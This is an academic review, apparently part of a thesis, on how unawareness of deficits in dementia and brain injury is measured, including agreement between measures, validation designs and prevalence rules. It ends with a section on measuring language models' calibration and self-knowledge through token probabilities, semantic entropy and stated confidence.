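The thesis reprints the study that Leicht, Berwig and Gertz published in 2010. They recruited 32 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, aged 67 to 85, from a memory clinic in Leipzig. Each came with a caregiver, usually a husband, wife or partner. The researchers used all three methods of measuring unawareness:

- An interview rating, on the same scale and with the same cut-off that Tondelli and colleagues used.
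- Six informant discrepancies, from questionnaires on recent memory, memory of the distant past, attention, daily activities, apathy and executive problems in everyday behaviour.
- Four tests, of word-list learning, concentration, the Stroop task and verbal fluency (switching between categories while naming words). After each test, patients said which fifth of people of their age and education they belonged in. The researchers compared the answer with published norms.

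They also gave the four tests to 26 healthy people of similar age, because healthy people misjudge their performance too.

#### Six abilities, perhaps one failure

According to the interview, 21 of the 32 patients were unaware. On all six questionnaires, caregivers reported significantly more trouble than patients did. The size of this gap differed between abilities, as did caregivers' ratings of how severe the deficit was.

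| Ability | Deficit, as rated by caregivers | Informant discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Recent memory | Highest | Larger |
| Daily activities | Middle | Larger |
| Apathy | Middle | Larger |
| Attention | Middle | Smaller |
| Memory of the distant past | Lowest | Smaller |
| Executive behaviour | Lowest | Smaller |

Because the two patterns are so similar, Leicht and her co-authors infer that patients probably have one general failure of insight, and that their discrepancies differ mostly because severity differs.

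This reading also fits their finding that patients' ratings of their deficits were almost unrelated to their caregivers' ratings, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.32, none significant. If a patient's answers barely reflect how bad a deficit is, the discrepancy between the two ratings will depend mostly on the caregiver's. Earlier work by Vasterling and colleagues is consistent with this, since caregivers reported more deficits over time while patients' self-ratings hardly changed.

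But the discrepancy does not always match severity. Caregivers rated attention and apathy as equally impaired (p = 0.888), yet the discrepancy was smaller for attention (p = 0.001). They rated recent memory as significantly worse than daily activities, yet the average discrepancy was smaller for memory (1.26 against 1.59 on scales of the same length), although that difference fell short of the researchers' strict threshold for multiple comparisons. Patients may therefore have recognised more of their memory problems than of their everyday difficulties, and more of their lapses of attention than of their apathy.

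These exceptions could come from real differences in insight or from the questionnaires. Most healthy people lose concentration at times, so a patient can admit to it without admitting to a disease. Someone who is apathetic may see no problem in doing less. The study gives good reason to distrust earlier claims of selective unawareness, but it doesn't show that insight is the same for every ability.

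#### Self-ratings on the tests

The interview rating correlated strongly with the discrepancy for daily activities and moderately with the discrepancy for recent memory. The performance discrepancy on the word list did not correlate significantly with any of these three measures.

Leicht and her co-authors deliberately matched the abilities being measured, comparing the word-list discrepancy with a questionnaire on recent memory and an interview that covered memory. The measures still disagreed, so a mismatch in subject matter cannot be the main reason for their low agreement, unless remembering a word list and remembering yesterday's events are too different to compare.

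However, the sample had only 32 patients, so a true correlation of 0.30 would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The word-list score may also have limited the correlation. No patient underestimated their performance, as we would expect if nearly all of them were in the lowest fifth, where underestimating is impossible. In that case the test scores would hardly vary, and the discrepancy would amount to the patient's self-rating minus one. The lack of correlation would then fit the data of Tondelli and colleagues, where the link between performance discrepancies and the interview nearly disappears when test scores are held constant.

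On average, patients overestimated themselves on the word list (by 1.69 categories), the fluency test (1.19) and the Stroop task (1.13), but not on the concentration test (−0.55), which was probably too easy. Leicht and her co-authors counted a patient as unaware on a test if the discrepancy was 2 or more. Of the 29 patients with complete data, four were unaware on none of the tests, 12 on one, five on two and eight on three.

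If unawareness on one test were unrelated to unawareness on another, about four patients would have been unaware on three or more tests. Eight were, which suggests that a general factor contributed, but it was not strong enough to make patients consistent across tests. Only 20 patients were unaware on the word list, a memory test, so at least nine of the 29 were not. Only four were unaware on no test, so at least five misjudged themselves badly on another test but not on the word list. Some of these mismatches will be noise, because each rests on a single self-rating with five options. Severity also matters, because a patient who does well on a test has little room to overestimate their performance.

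### Monitoring memory and monitoring movement

Chapman and colleagues used another way to test whether unawareness of memory loss reflects a general failure of self-monitoring. Their 35 patients with Alzheimer's disease predicted their own memory performance question by question, as described earlier, and also did a task unrelated to memory. If the failure is general, unaware patients should do worse on both.

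In the second task, the aim was to move a cursor along the bottom of a screen to catch falling Xs and avoid falling Os. The patient controlled the cursor in eight ten-second rounds, and the computer controlled it in another eight. The researchers left out eight mixed rounds. After each round, patients said who had been in control, which psychologists call a judgement of agency.

| Score | Unaware patients (20) | Aware patients (15) | p |
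|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on the memory task (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Correct agency judgements (0 to 16) | 8.30 | 8.60 | 0.76 |
| Correct when the patient was in control (0 to 8) | 5.90 | 6.20 | 0.61 |
| Correct when the computer was in control (0 to 8) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.00 |

Unaware patients were much worse at monitoring their memory but no worse at judging who controlled the cursor. Chapman and colleagues conclude that unawareness of memory loss comes at least partly from a fault in monitoring memory specifically. The result is evidence against a completely general failure.

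The agency scores weaken that conclusion. Guessing would give an average score of 8 out of 16, and both groups scored barely above that. Patients said they were in control in about 75% of the rounds they controlled and about 70% of the rounds the computer controlled. They could hardly tell the two situations apart, so the task had little chance of showing that one group monitored better than the other. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups is also wide. Unaware patients could be as much as 2.25 points worse, which is a substantial gap when the standard deviation is under three points.

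The two kinds of monitoring were modestly correlated. Discrimination on the memory task correlated at 0.30 with correct judgements in the rounds that patients controlled. The published p-value of 0.04 is from a one-tailed test, in which only a positive correlation counts as evidence. The ordinary two-tailed value is about 0.08, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.58. In the rounds that the computer controlled, the correlation was 0.11. Patients who tended to claim control would score well in the rounds they controlled and badly in the computer's rounds, so the 0.30 could partly reflect that tendency.

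Chapman and colleagues suggest that momentary judgements are linked across abilities, while a patient's general view of their memory is linked only to how well they monitor memory. The data are compatible with this but too weak to establish it. They also do not show whether a patient can be aware of one deficit and unaware of another, because the cursor task included no questions about movement deficits.

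### Separate scores in the brain

If unawareness of memory problems and unawareness of other problems have separate causes, they might be associated with damage to different parts of the brain. In *Neuroanatomical and cognitive correlates of domain-specific anosognosia in early Alzheimer's disease*, Valera-Bermejo, De Marco and colleagues (2020) studied this in 53 people with mild Alzheimer's disease or the mild cognitive impairment that precedes it. They calculated one informant discrepancy from nine yes-or-no questions about memory and another from six about executive abilities and daily activities.

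Patients with higher discrepancies on the non-memory questions had less grey matter in several areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in detecting errors and conflicts. The memory discrepancy was not significantly related to grey matter anywhere, but patients with higher memory discrepancies did worse at recalling a story (a correlation of −0.43) and at naming members of a category (−0.45). The non-memory discrepancy was not significantly related to any cognitive test.

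Although this looks like two kinds of unawareness with different causes, one significant and one non-significant result do not show that the two relationships differ. They may be nearly the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold, so the researchers needed to compare them directly to show a difference. The researchers also adjusted for hippocampal volume as a measure of disease severity. If hippocampal damage stops patients updating their view of their memory, as Tondelli and colleagues proposed, this adjustment could have removed the link expected for a memory discrepancy.

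The questionnaire scores suggest that unawareness of memory problems overlaps a good deal with unawareness of other problems. The average discrepancy was 1.34 on the nine memory questions and 1.04 on the six others, or about 15% and 17% of the maximum, so on average patients were no more unaware of memory problems than of other problems. The published standard deviations imply that the two scores correlate at about 0.56. If each had a reliability of 0.7, which is plausible for so few yes-or-no questions, the true correlation would be about 0.80. But the same informant supplied both scores, which probably inflates this figure.

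Valera-Bermejo, De Marco and Venneri (2022), in *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia*, examined how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while patients rested in the scanner. The memory score was associated with weaker involvement of an area at the back of the left hemisphere in a network that supports attention and planning. The non-memory score was associated with stronger involvement of the cerebellum in a different network that is active when people think about themselves.

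The 53 patients seem to be the same as in the 2020 study, so this is not independent confirmation. The researchers related five networks to three scores (memory, non-memory and total) and found five significant results. They corrected for the many locations within each brain map, but none of the five results would remain significant after a further correction for the 15 combinations of network and score. The imaging evidence therefore gives only weak support for separate mechanisms.

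### Healthy people judging different abilities

Studies of healthy people avoid the severity confound, because the participants have no disease that affects some abilities more than others. If a single capacity for self-monitoring exists, people who judge their memory well should also judge other performances well. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2011 study of older people without dementia, by some of the same researchers, that found such a link between monitoring memory and judging who controls a cursor. The cursor task used the same rounds as the one Chapman and colleagues gave to patients with Alzheimer's disease, who scored near chance.

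In the healthy group in Leicht's study, however, the average error depended on the test. They judged their performance on the word list almost exactly right (−0.04) but underestimated themselves by about a whole category on the fluency test (−1.12) and the concentration test (−1.04). The correlation between their self-ratings and their results also varied, at 0.49 for fluency, 0.41 for the Stroop task, 0.29 for the word list and −0.18 for concentration.

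The study had only 26 people, and the intervals around even the highest and lowest of these correlations overlap, so the true values may be closer together. The group was also unusual, since everyone in it cared for someone who attended a memory clinic. Still, the results give reason not to treat every difference between abilities as a symptom. Healthy people can be accurate about one test and too modest about another, partly because success is easier to judge on some tests. People can count the words they recall, but they can't easily tell whether their speed on a concentration test is good for their age.

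The two findings are compatible, because people can differ in a general ability to monitor themselves while everyone finds some performances easier to judge than others. A link across tasks means that people who judge themselves better than others do on one task tend to do so on other tasks. The average errors in Leicht's healthy group show which tests the group as a whole judged well.

### Why measures of the same ability agree better

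In the 2011 study by Clare and colleagues, the accuracy of self-ratings on memory tests correlated more strongly with the informant discrepancy for memory (0.42) than with the discrepancy for daily activities (0.11). The difference is probably real. If the two discrepancies correlate with each other at about 0.5, a gap this large would arise by chance in roughly one in a thousand samples of 101 people. Agreement does seem to be higher when both measures cover the same ability, as we would expect if patients had separate insight into each ability.

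The severity confound can produce the same pattern even if no patient is more aware of one deficit than of another. If all patients had the same fixed, outdated view of themselves, they would give the same answers whatever their condition. A relative's report of memory trouble would then determine the memory discrepancy, and the score on a memory test would determine the accuracy of the self-rating. The two would agree because both depend on how bad the patient's memory is. The discrepancy for daily activities would agree less well, because everyday difficulties also depend on planning, movement and the help the patient receives.

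Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing patients whose memory and everyday abilities are impaired to the same degree. If insight is general, each patient should overlook about the same share of both deficits. If it is specific to each ability, some patients should consistently overlook most of one deficit and little of the other.

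## One construct, several, or a loose family

Measurement error, differences in when people are asked, and differences in which ability they are asked about can all lower the agreement between measures of unawareness. How much this matters depends on what the scores should have in common. Researchers who use one name for an interview, a questionnaire and a test comparison may be making any of four assumptions about this.

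Researchers may think that each patient has a single degree of unawareness, which every method measures with a good deal of noise. Or they may think that unawareness consists of several traits that tend to go together, as a large vocabulary and a good memory do, so that a patient can score high on one and only moderately on another.

A composite, by contrast, is defined by its parts, which don't have to be correlated. A life-stress score, for example, adds up events such as a bereavement, a redundancy and a house move, and it is no worse a score if people who have lost a parent are no more likely to move house. Unawareness could be a composite of this kind, made up of not acknowledging the illness, not noticing errors and not foreseeing trouble.

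"Unawareness" may also cover separate phenomena that only look alike, just as "jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemistry. An average of the two minerals' properties would not accurately describe either one.

| What unawareness is | Agreement after correcting for error | Causes and outcomes | Sensible way to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, measured badly | Close to 1 | The same for every measure, though weaker for noisy ones | One averaged score |
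| Several correlated traits | Between 0 and 1, even with severity held constant | Partly different | One score for each trait |
| A composite | Any value, including 0 | The total predicts something useful | A total with agreed parts |
| Separate phenomena with one name | Near 0 with severity held constant | Different | Separate scores and no total |

Low raw correlations are compatible with every row. Correcting for measurement error gives some evidence against a single trait, since the correlation of 0.44 between questionnaire and interview in Clare's 2011 study rose only to about 0.51. No correlation can refute the composite, so anyone who defends it has to explain what the total is for and why those parts belong in it.

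### Several traits by several methods

A correlation between two measures of one trait does not show what else might have raised or lowered it. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a larger design to deal with this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, arguing that every score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. The two qualities are unlikely to be so closely related, so the raters' general impression of each teacher probably shaped both ratings.

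To separate trait from method, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and calculate every correlation. Campbell and Fiske then make four checks:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
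4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is in use.

In their invented example, one trait measured by two methods gives a correlation of 0.57, two traits measured by one method give 0.51, and two traits measured by two different methods give 0.22. In real data, agreement between methods is often much weaker. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but a classmate's rating and a word-association test of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

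A measure can also fail by correlating too strongly with measures of something else. In Campbell and Fiske's classic case, the parts of a social intelligence test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.40 with unlike parts of an ordinary test of mental ability, so there was no evidence that social intelligence was a separate construct.

Measures of unawareness may have a similar problem. In the 27 patients whom Tondelli and colleagues tested in 2018, the informant discrepancy correlated more strongly with scores on the Frontal Assessment Battery (0.75 in absolute value) than with the interview rating (0.61). The questionnaire may therefore reflect executive decline as much as unawareness, although with so few patients the order of the two correlations could easily reverse.

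The design works best when the methods are independent. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which staff and teammates rated the same people and agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the people's self-ratings, partly because the staff had seen the teammates' ratings. Hearing from a caregiver before rating a patient can influence a clinician in much the same way.

### What the 101 patients fill in

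Clare's 2011 study can fill part of such a table. The objects of awareness serve as the traits, and the two methods are the informant discrepancy and the comparison of self-ratings with test results (labeled "test comparison" in the table).

| | Informant discrepancy, memory | Informant discrepancy, daily activities | Test comparison, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informant discrepancy, daily activities | About 0.41 (average for different objects) | | |
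| Test comparison, memory | 0.42 | 0.11 | |
| Test comparison, daily activities | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Two objects and two methods give four measures, with six correlations between them. Three of the correlations are missing because the researchers tested performance on memory only. The interview doesn't fit the table because a single rating covers several objects.

The study passes the first check because 0.42 is well above zero, and the second because 0.42 is also well above 0.11. It fails the third because agreement is about the same when the method changes and the object stays the same (0.42) as when the object changes and the method stays the same (0.41). The fourth check cannot be done without the missing row.

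A rough calculation shows how the three figures fit together. It assumes that every score consists of a general part common to all the measures, a part for the object, a part for the method and a remainder, and that these parts are unrelated and account for the same shares of the variation in every score. Measures that differ in both object and method share only the general part, which therefore accounts for 11% of the variation. Measures of the same object by different methods share the general and object parts, which together account for 42%, so the object part accounts for 31%. By the same reasoning, the method part accounts for 30%. The remaining 28% is error and anything peculiar to one measure.

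The estimate of the general part rests on one correlation, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.30. If the true correlation were 0.30, the general part would be 30%, and the parts for object and method would shrink to about 12% and 11%. The object part also includes severity, because the questionnaire and the test comparison both give higher scores to patients with worse memories. Even so, a single trait with unrelated errors would not explain the drop from 0.42 to 0.11 without some special explanation.

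To fill the missing row, researchers would have patients do an everyday task, such as paying a bill or heating a meal, and then rate how well they did it. If insight is specific to the object, these ratings should agree with the questionnaire about daily activities but hardly at all with the one about memory. If the timing of the judgement matters most, they should agree better with the memory-test ratings than with either questionnaire.

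Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original method relies on raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and has no formal test of whether one correlation exceeds another. Their version uses several questions for each combination and estimates the correlations between the underlying traits. They demonstrated it on 18,047 students, using five traits, such as interest and self-concept, in each of five school subjects.

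They also treat the two sides of the table as equals, because what one researcher considers "method" may be what another wants to study. In awareness research, a questionnaire may draw on stored self-knowledge, while a rating given after a test may draw on online monitoring. The 30% for method could then reflect real differences between patients. But such a design needs many more patients than awareness studies usually recruit.

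A complete table exists for head injury, but it varies the questionnaire and the informant, not the object. Sherer, Hart and Nick calculated four discrepancies from two questionnaires and two informants. If the four reflected one trait and had unrelated errors, the correlation between any two would be the product of their correlations with the trait. The six correlations form three pairs that each use all four measures, and the product of the two correlations in each pair should then be the same. It is 0.42 for the two correlations between measures with the same questionnaire, 0.31 for the two with the same informant and 0.13 for the two where both differ. One trait with unrelated errors therefore doesn't fit, but one trait could still fit if we add the effects of sharing an informant and of subtracting the same self-rating, which we know are large.

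### Three positions on what the scores measure

The psychiatrists Ivana Marková and German Berrios come closest to saying that the measures capture separate phenomena. They hold that awareness is always awareness of something, and that the method helps determine what that something is. *Pathologies of awareness*, the introduction to a journal issue for which they reviewed the available measures, summarises their argument that the measures rest on different definitions of awareness and address different objects. The measures therefore bring out different phenomena, and researchers cannot simply compare the results. The introduction adds that researchers define many symptoms of impaired awareness by the tasks that reveal them, not by any deeper understanding.

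Marková (1997), in *Towards a Structure of Insight*, compared insight into memory in 56 patients with an organic memory problem and 44 psychiatric patients without one. She found differences in kind as well as in degree. Such differences might arise if, for example, a depressed man is convinced that his sound memory is failing, while a woman with Alzheimer's disease thinks that her failing memory is sound. A discrepancy score puts them at opposite ends of one scale, though their mistakes may have nothing in common.

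Marková, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Phenomena of awareness in dementia*, analysed three questionnaires from 101 people with early-stage dementia. The patterns of discrepancies differed significantly between memory, daily activities, and social and emotional functioning. The researchers concluded that awareness of each was "structurally different", because different objects call for different kinds of judgement. A person can notice forgetting a name, but whether they are still considerate is a matter of opinion and depends on other people's reactions.

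Leicht objects that differences in severity alone could produce such patterns. A more serious problem is that the position is hard to test. If each method creates its own object, low correlations confirm the theory, but high ones don't necessarily count against it.

The physicist Percy Bridgman took a similar view of measurement in general, writing in 1927 that a different set of operations strictly defines a different concept, which should have its own name. Campbell and Fiske replied that two methods need to converge only partly, and that with only one method researchers can't separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the method. Interviews and informant discrepancies correlated at 0.61 in Tondelli's patients and 0.65 after head injury. These two measures meet Campbell and Fiske's standard, even allowing for the relatives who contribute to both, but performance discrepancies mostly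 don't.

Clare's position is more moderate. Her Levels of Awareness Framework allows researchers to keep the general word as long as they specify the level of awareness, its object and the method. In *Memory awareness profiles differentiate mild cognitive impairment from early-stage dementia*, Clare, Whitaker and colleagues note that researchers often treat people's opinion of their own memory as equivalent to their monitoring of a particular performance. The framework implies that these are different phenomena, and Clare's team tested this by comparing groups with different degrees of impairment. Profiles based on both kinds of judgement distinguished mild cognitive impairment from early dementia.

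The Healthcare Awareness Profile Interview applies this idea in the clinic. Alexander and colleagues designed it after finding that many existing measures are based on the assumption that awareness is a unified construct. The interview gives separate results for memory, everyday tasks, mobility, social and emotional functioning, and awareness of the condition itself. Two of its items nearly measure one object by two methods. In one, the patient repeats a short news story and rates the attempt. In the other, the patient and a relative each rate how well the patient can usually remember a news story from the radio. The interview took under 11 minutes on average with 31 people.

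The differences within a profile, though, are less reliable than the scores themselves. If the scores for two objects each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.41, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.7 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. About half of the apparent unevenness in patients' profiles would then be measurement error, and 0.7 is optimistic for scores based on a few questions. Clare's framework can also describe almost any set of results after the fact, so it is testable only if someone predicts in advance which scores should agree.

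Tondelli and colleagues propose that memory loss leaves patients with an out-of-date picture of themselves. This single cause could be compatible with low correlations among measures, but it explains some measures better than others. An outdated self-image would distort answers in an interview or on a questionnaire. But a patient who has just struggled to repeat a story doesn't need an up-to-date self-image to notice the struggle, so the mechanism can explain inaccurate ratings given after a test only if patients ignore how the test went and answer from general belief. It also can't explain why a stroke patient with a good memory denies that an arm is paralysed.

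The evidence so far seems to best support treating unawareness in dementia as several correlated traits. The interview and the questionnaire measure nearly the same trait, while ratings of test performance measure a more distinct one. The case for separate phenomena is stronger when we compare diseases, because a woman who thinks she has moved a paralysed arm and a man who has forgotten his missed appointments may share little besides a diagnosis of unawareness.

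### Whether the measures predict different things

If the measures reflect different traits, they should differ in what they predict. Those differences matter more to patients than the correlations among the measures do, because a clinician who wants to know whether someone can return to work needs the measure that best predicts a return to work.

In the second part of their 2021 review, Dromer and colleagues found 16 studies of how unawareness after head injury affects outcomes. Thirteen linked poor self-awareness to worse rehabilitation, everyday functioning, social life or work, and to a heavier burden on relatives. Cocchini (2012) cites several studies of stroke in which unawareness interfered with recovery and rehabilitation.

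Injury severity and impaired executive function could also explain these links, since either could hinder a return to work on its own. According to Dromer and colleagues, 8 of 10 studies tied unawareness to injury severity and 12 of 15 tied it to impaired executive function. A count that pools all the instruments also can't show whether interviews predict better than questionnaires. Few researchers have compared instruments directly, and the two questionnaires that Sherer, Hart and Nick used predicted employability about equally well.

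Research on dementia offers better evidence that the object matters. Gallingani and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of unawareness and psychiatric symptoms. In one, Starkstein and colleagues studied 170 people with Alzheimer's disease and separated unawareness of cognitive deficits from unawareness of behavioural problems. Patients who were unaware of cognitive deficits tended to be less depressed and more apathetic, and to have more psychotic symptoms. Mania and pathological laughing predicted unawareness of behavioural problems. Two sets of predictors for two scores from one questionnaire are what we would expect from partly separate traits. (A full test would compare the strength of each link directly.)

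Another study in the review, by Verhülsdonk and colleagues, shows how a method can produce such a finding. In 47 people with Alzheimer's disease, greater unawareness was associated with more depression when caregivers reported the depression, but not when patients did. The measure of unawareness also used the caregiver's answers, so a caregiver who tended to report more problems would raise both scores. Campbell and Fiske had warned that two traits measured by the same method can appear related for that reason alone. Patients who overlook their memory problems may also overlook their low mood, so neither the caregiver's nor the patient's report is an obvious standard for measuring depression.

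*Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease* (2025) found no link between unawareness and work among 117 carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of movement, thinking and mood. On a scale from 0 (unable to work) to 3 (working normally), those classed as unaware averaged 2.5 and the others 2.6. But the study excluded anyone who had stopped working more than two years earlier. Both averages were close to the top of the scale, which left little variation to predict.

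### Prevalence under "any" and "all"

The estimate that 20–80% of people with Alzheimer's disease are unaware is too wide to be much use in planning care. Gallingani and colleagues add that the figure rises when researchers count milder forms, and they found no consensus on the most accurate method. Cocchini suspects that diagnostic tools have also led researchers to underestimate long-lasting unawareness after stroke.

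In the Huntington's study, where a positive result on any one method was enough, the rule for combining measures largely settled the answer.

| Method | People classed as unaware, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| A physician or a neuropsychologist | 24 |
| Comparison with a relative | 5 |
| Comparison with test performance | 6 |
| Any of the three | 30 (25.6%) |

The three separate counts add up to 35, five more than the 30 people in the combined group. So between three and five people appear in more than one count, and at most two appear in all three. Requiring all three methods to agree would have put the prevalence under 2%.

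Agreement was poor even within the clinical rating. Physicians classed 13 people as unaware and neuropsychologists 17, but they agreed on only six. They agreed that 79 others were aware. If both professionals rated everyone whom either classed as unaware, kappa is about 0.3, far below the roughly 0.7 that Turró-Garriga and colleagues found between an examiner's rating and a questionnaire in Alzheimer's disease.

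The cut-off for the other two methods also limits what we can learn from the counts. People counted as unaware if their discrepancy was at least 1.96 standard deviations from the sample's average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.5% of people lie that far out on one side, or 5% on both sides. The rates in the study were 4.3% for the method using relatives and 5.1% for the one using test performance. If everyone in the sample had become equally less aware, the average would have shifted too, and these percentages would not have changed.

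On a questionnaire about apathy, disinhibition and executive difficulties, people classed as unaware rated themselves worse on average (102.9) than the aware group rated themselves (74.7) and worse than their relatives rated them (93.5). The clinicians, who identified most of the unaware group, may have had other deficits in mind, such as involuntary movements. If so, the label "unaware" covered people who knew a good deal about the problems on the questionnaire.

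An invented example shows how such rules can affect a comparison between studies. Two clinics each assess 100 patients with an interview, a questionnaire and a test comparison. Patients at the first clinic have mild dementia, and those at the second have moderate dementia.

| Classed as unaware by | Mild dementia | Moderate dementia |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 12 | 35 |
| Interview and questionnaire only | 13 | 20 |
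| Interview and test comparison only | 5 | 7 |
| Questionnaire and test comparison only | 4 | 5 |
| Interview only | 10 | 8 |
| Questionnaire only | 6 | 5 |
| Test comparison only | 9 | 5 |
| None | 41 | 15 |

In both clinics the interview and questionnaire labels correlate at about 0.45, and each correlates with the test comparison at about 0.25. These values are roughly what real studies find. The prevalence under each rule is as follows.

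| Rule | Mild dementia | Moderate dementia |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 12% | 35% |
| At least two | 34% | 67% |
| Any one | 59% | 85% |

If both clinics use the same rule, unawareness is more common in moderate dementia. But if the first clinic uses "any" and the second uses "all", they will report 59% and 35%, and a reader may conclude that patients gain awareness as the disease gets worse. Depending on the rule, the clinics could report anything from 12% to 85% from the same patient answers, a range as wide as the one in the literature.

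The choice of rule depends on what one takes unawareness to be. If it is one trait, both rules waste information. If each of three measures wrongly labels 10% of aware patients as unaware, and these errors are unrelated, the "any" rule would mislabel 27% of aware patients. If each measure detects 80% of unaware patients and the misses are unrelated, the "all" rule would detect only 51%. Averaging the scores and applying a single cut-off would usually do better than either rule.

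The "any" rule is easier to defend if the measures reflect different failures that each matter, since a patient who admits he has dementia but doesn't notice his errors at the stove still needs supervision. Even then, a clinician has to know which measure produced the label, because a patient who notices his errors but insists that he isn't ill needs a different kind of help.

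## What each measure of a language model's self-knowledge reads

Researchers also have several ways to measure how well an AI language model judges its own abilities. They can ask the model how confident it is, much as a clinician asks a patient to rate their own performance on a test. They can also read the probabilities the model calculates as it writes, which have no counterpart in the clinic.

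A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" is more likely than "Tokyo". Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then calculates probabilities for the next one. The same question normally gets the same answer if the software always picks the most probable token, but answers can differ if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

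| Measure | What the model receives | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The question and the text of an answer | The probability of that text |
| P(True) | The question, an answer and the options "true" and "false" | The probability of the option "true" |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The same question several times | How often the answers mean the same thing |
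| Verbalized confidence | The question, its answer and a request for a rating | A number or phrase that the model writes |
| Pre-task forecast | The question or task, before any attempt | An estimated chance of success |
| Confidence after the task | The task and the finished work | An estimated chance that the work is right |

A rating that the model writes is a string of tokens, so it can change from one attempt to the next. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore averages ten ratings to get each verbalized confidence score.

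### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where each one takes the earlier tokens as given:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n − 1)

The prompt is the text the model receives, and the vertical bar means "given". An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, their product. Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) therefore uses the geometric mean (the nth root of the product, for n tokens), which is 0.71 here.

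The geometric mean removes the effect of length but still mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about fact. Suppose a user asks two models for the capital of France. Model A gives a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "France's capital is Paris". Model B gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "Lyon" and 0.2 to "Marseille". Both give "Paris" 0.5, even though model A's other answers also name Paris and model B's name different cities.

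Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separated the two by having models answer each question ten times and grouping the answers that implied one another. They then calculated the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p, where p is the probability of each group

Model A's answers all fall into one group, so its entropy is 0, while Model B's is 1.03. If every wording counted as a separate answer, both models would score 1.03.

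This method detects guesses, such as when a model names one target for a cancer drug on some attempts and a different target on others. It doesn't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time, because the answers agree. It can also group answers incorrectly. When one model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers.

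A newer version, in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), groups answers by numerical representations of their meaning and adds up the probabilities within each group. Another, in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), also records the probability left over for text outside the researcher's groups, which could be another answer or just a phrasing the researcher didn't anticipate.

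Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had earlier avoided free wording in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave a model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and called the probability of "A" P(True). Each option has a single label, so the probability isn't split among different phrasings. P(True) still depended on the prompt, tending to stay near 50% without worked examples and becoming better calibrated with them. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline for newer methods, including Farquhar and colleagues'.

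Token probability depends on the text before the answer as well as on the answer. Kim and Kang took the answers of five small open models (models that anyone can download and inspect) and changed only the preceding text. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and its probability. This is likely because models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word reply improbable even when it is right.

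Stated confidence also depends on wording. On one set of trivia questions, Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers in two accepted forms, and the models rated the standard form 0.114 higher on average than the alternative. Across their tests, the models rated a right answer only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question, about half the difference that wording made on the trivia questions.

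### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge these measures on calibration and discrimination, as they do patients' predictions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) provides figures that show how to calculate both. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, at first stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its trivia answers, although only 57.2% were right. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 other questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence that reflected how many of the ten answers were right.

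After training, the model stated either 5% or 95% for 992 of 1,000 new questions. The published percentages give these counts.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 384 | 114 |
| 5% | 494 | 110 | 384 |

Cosentino and colleagues' calibration score is the difference between a model's average stated confidence and the percentage of its answers that are right. This model's average confidence was 50.2% and 49.8% of its answers were right, so its score is almost perfect. But it was right only 77% of the time when it stated 95% confidence and 22% of the time when it stated 5%, and these two errors cancel out in the average.

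Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averaging the size of the gap in each:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The gaps here are 0.18 and 0.17, so the error is about 0.18, where 0 is perfect.

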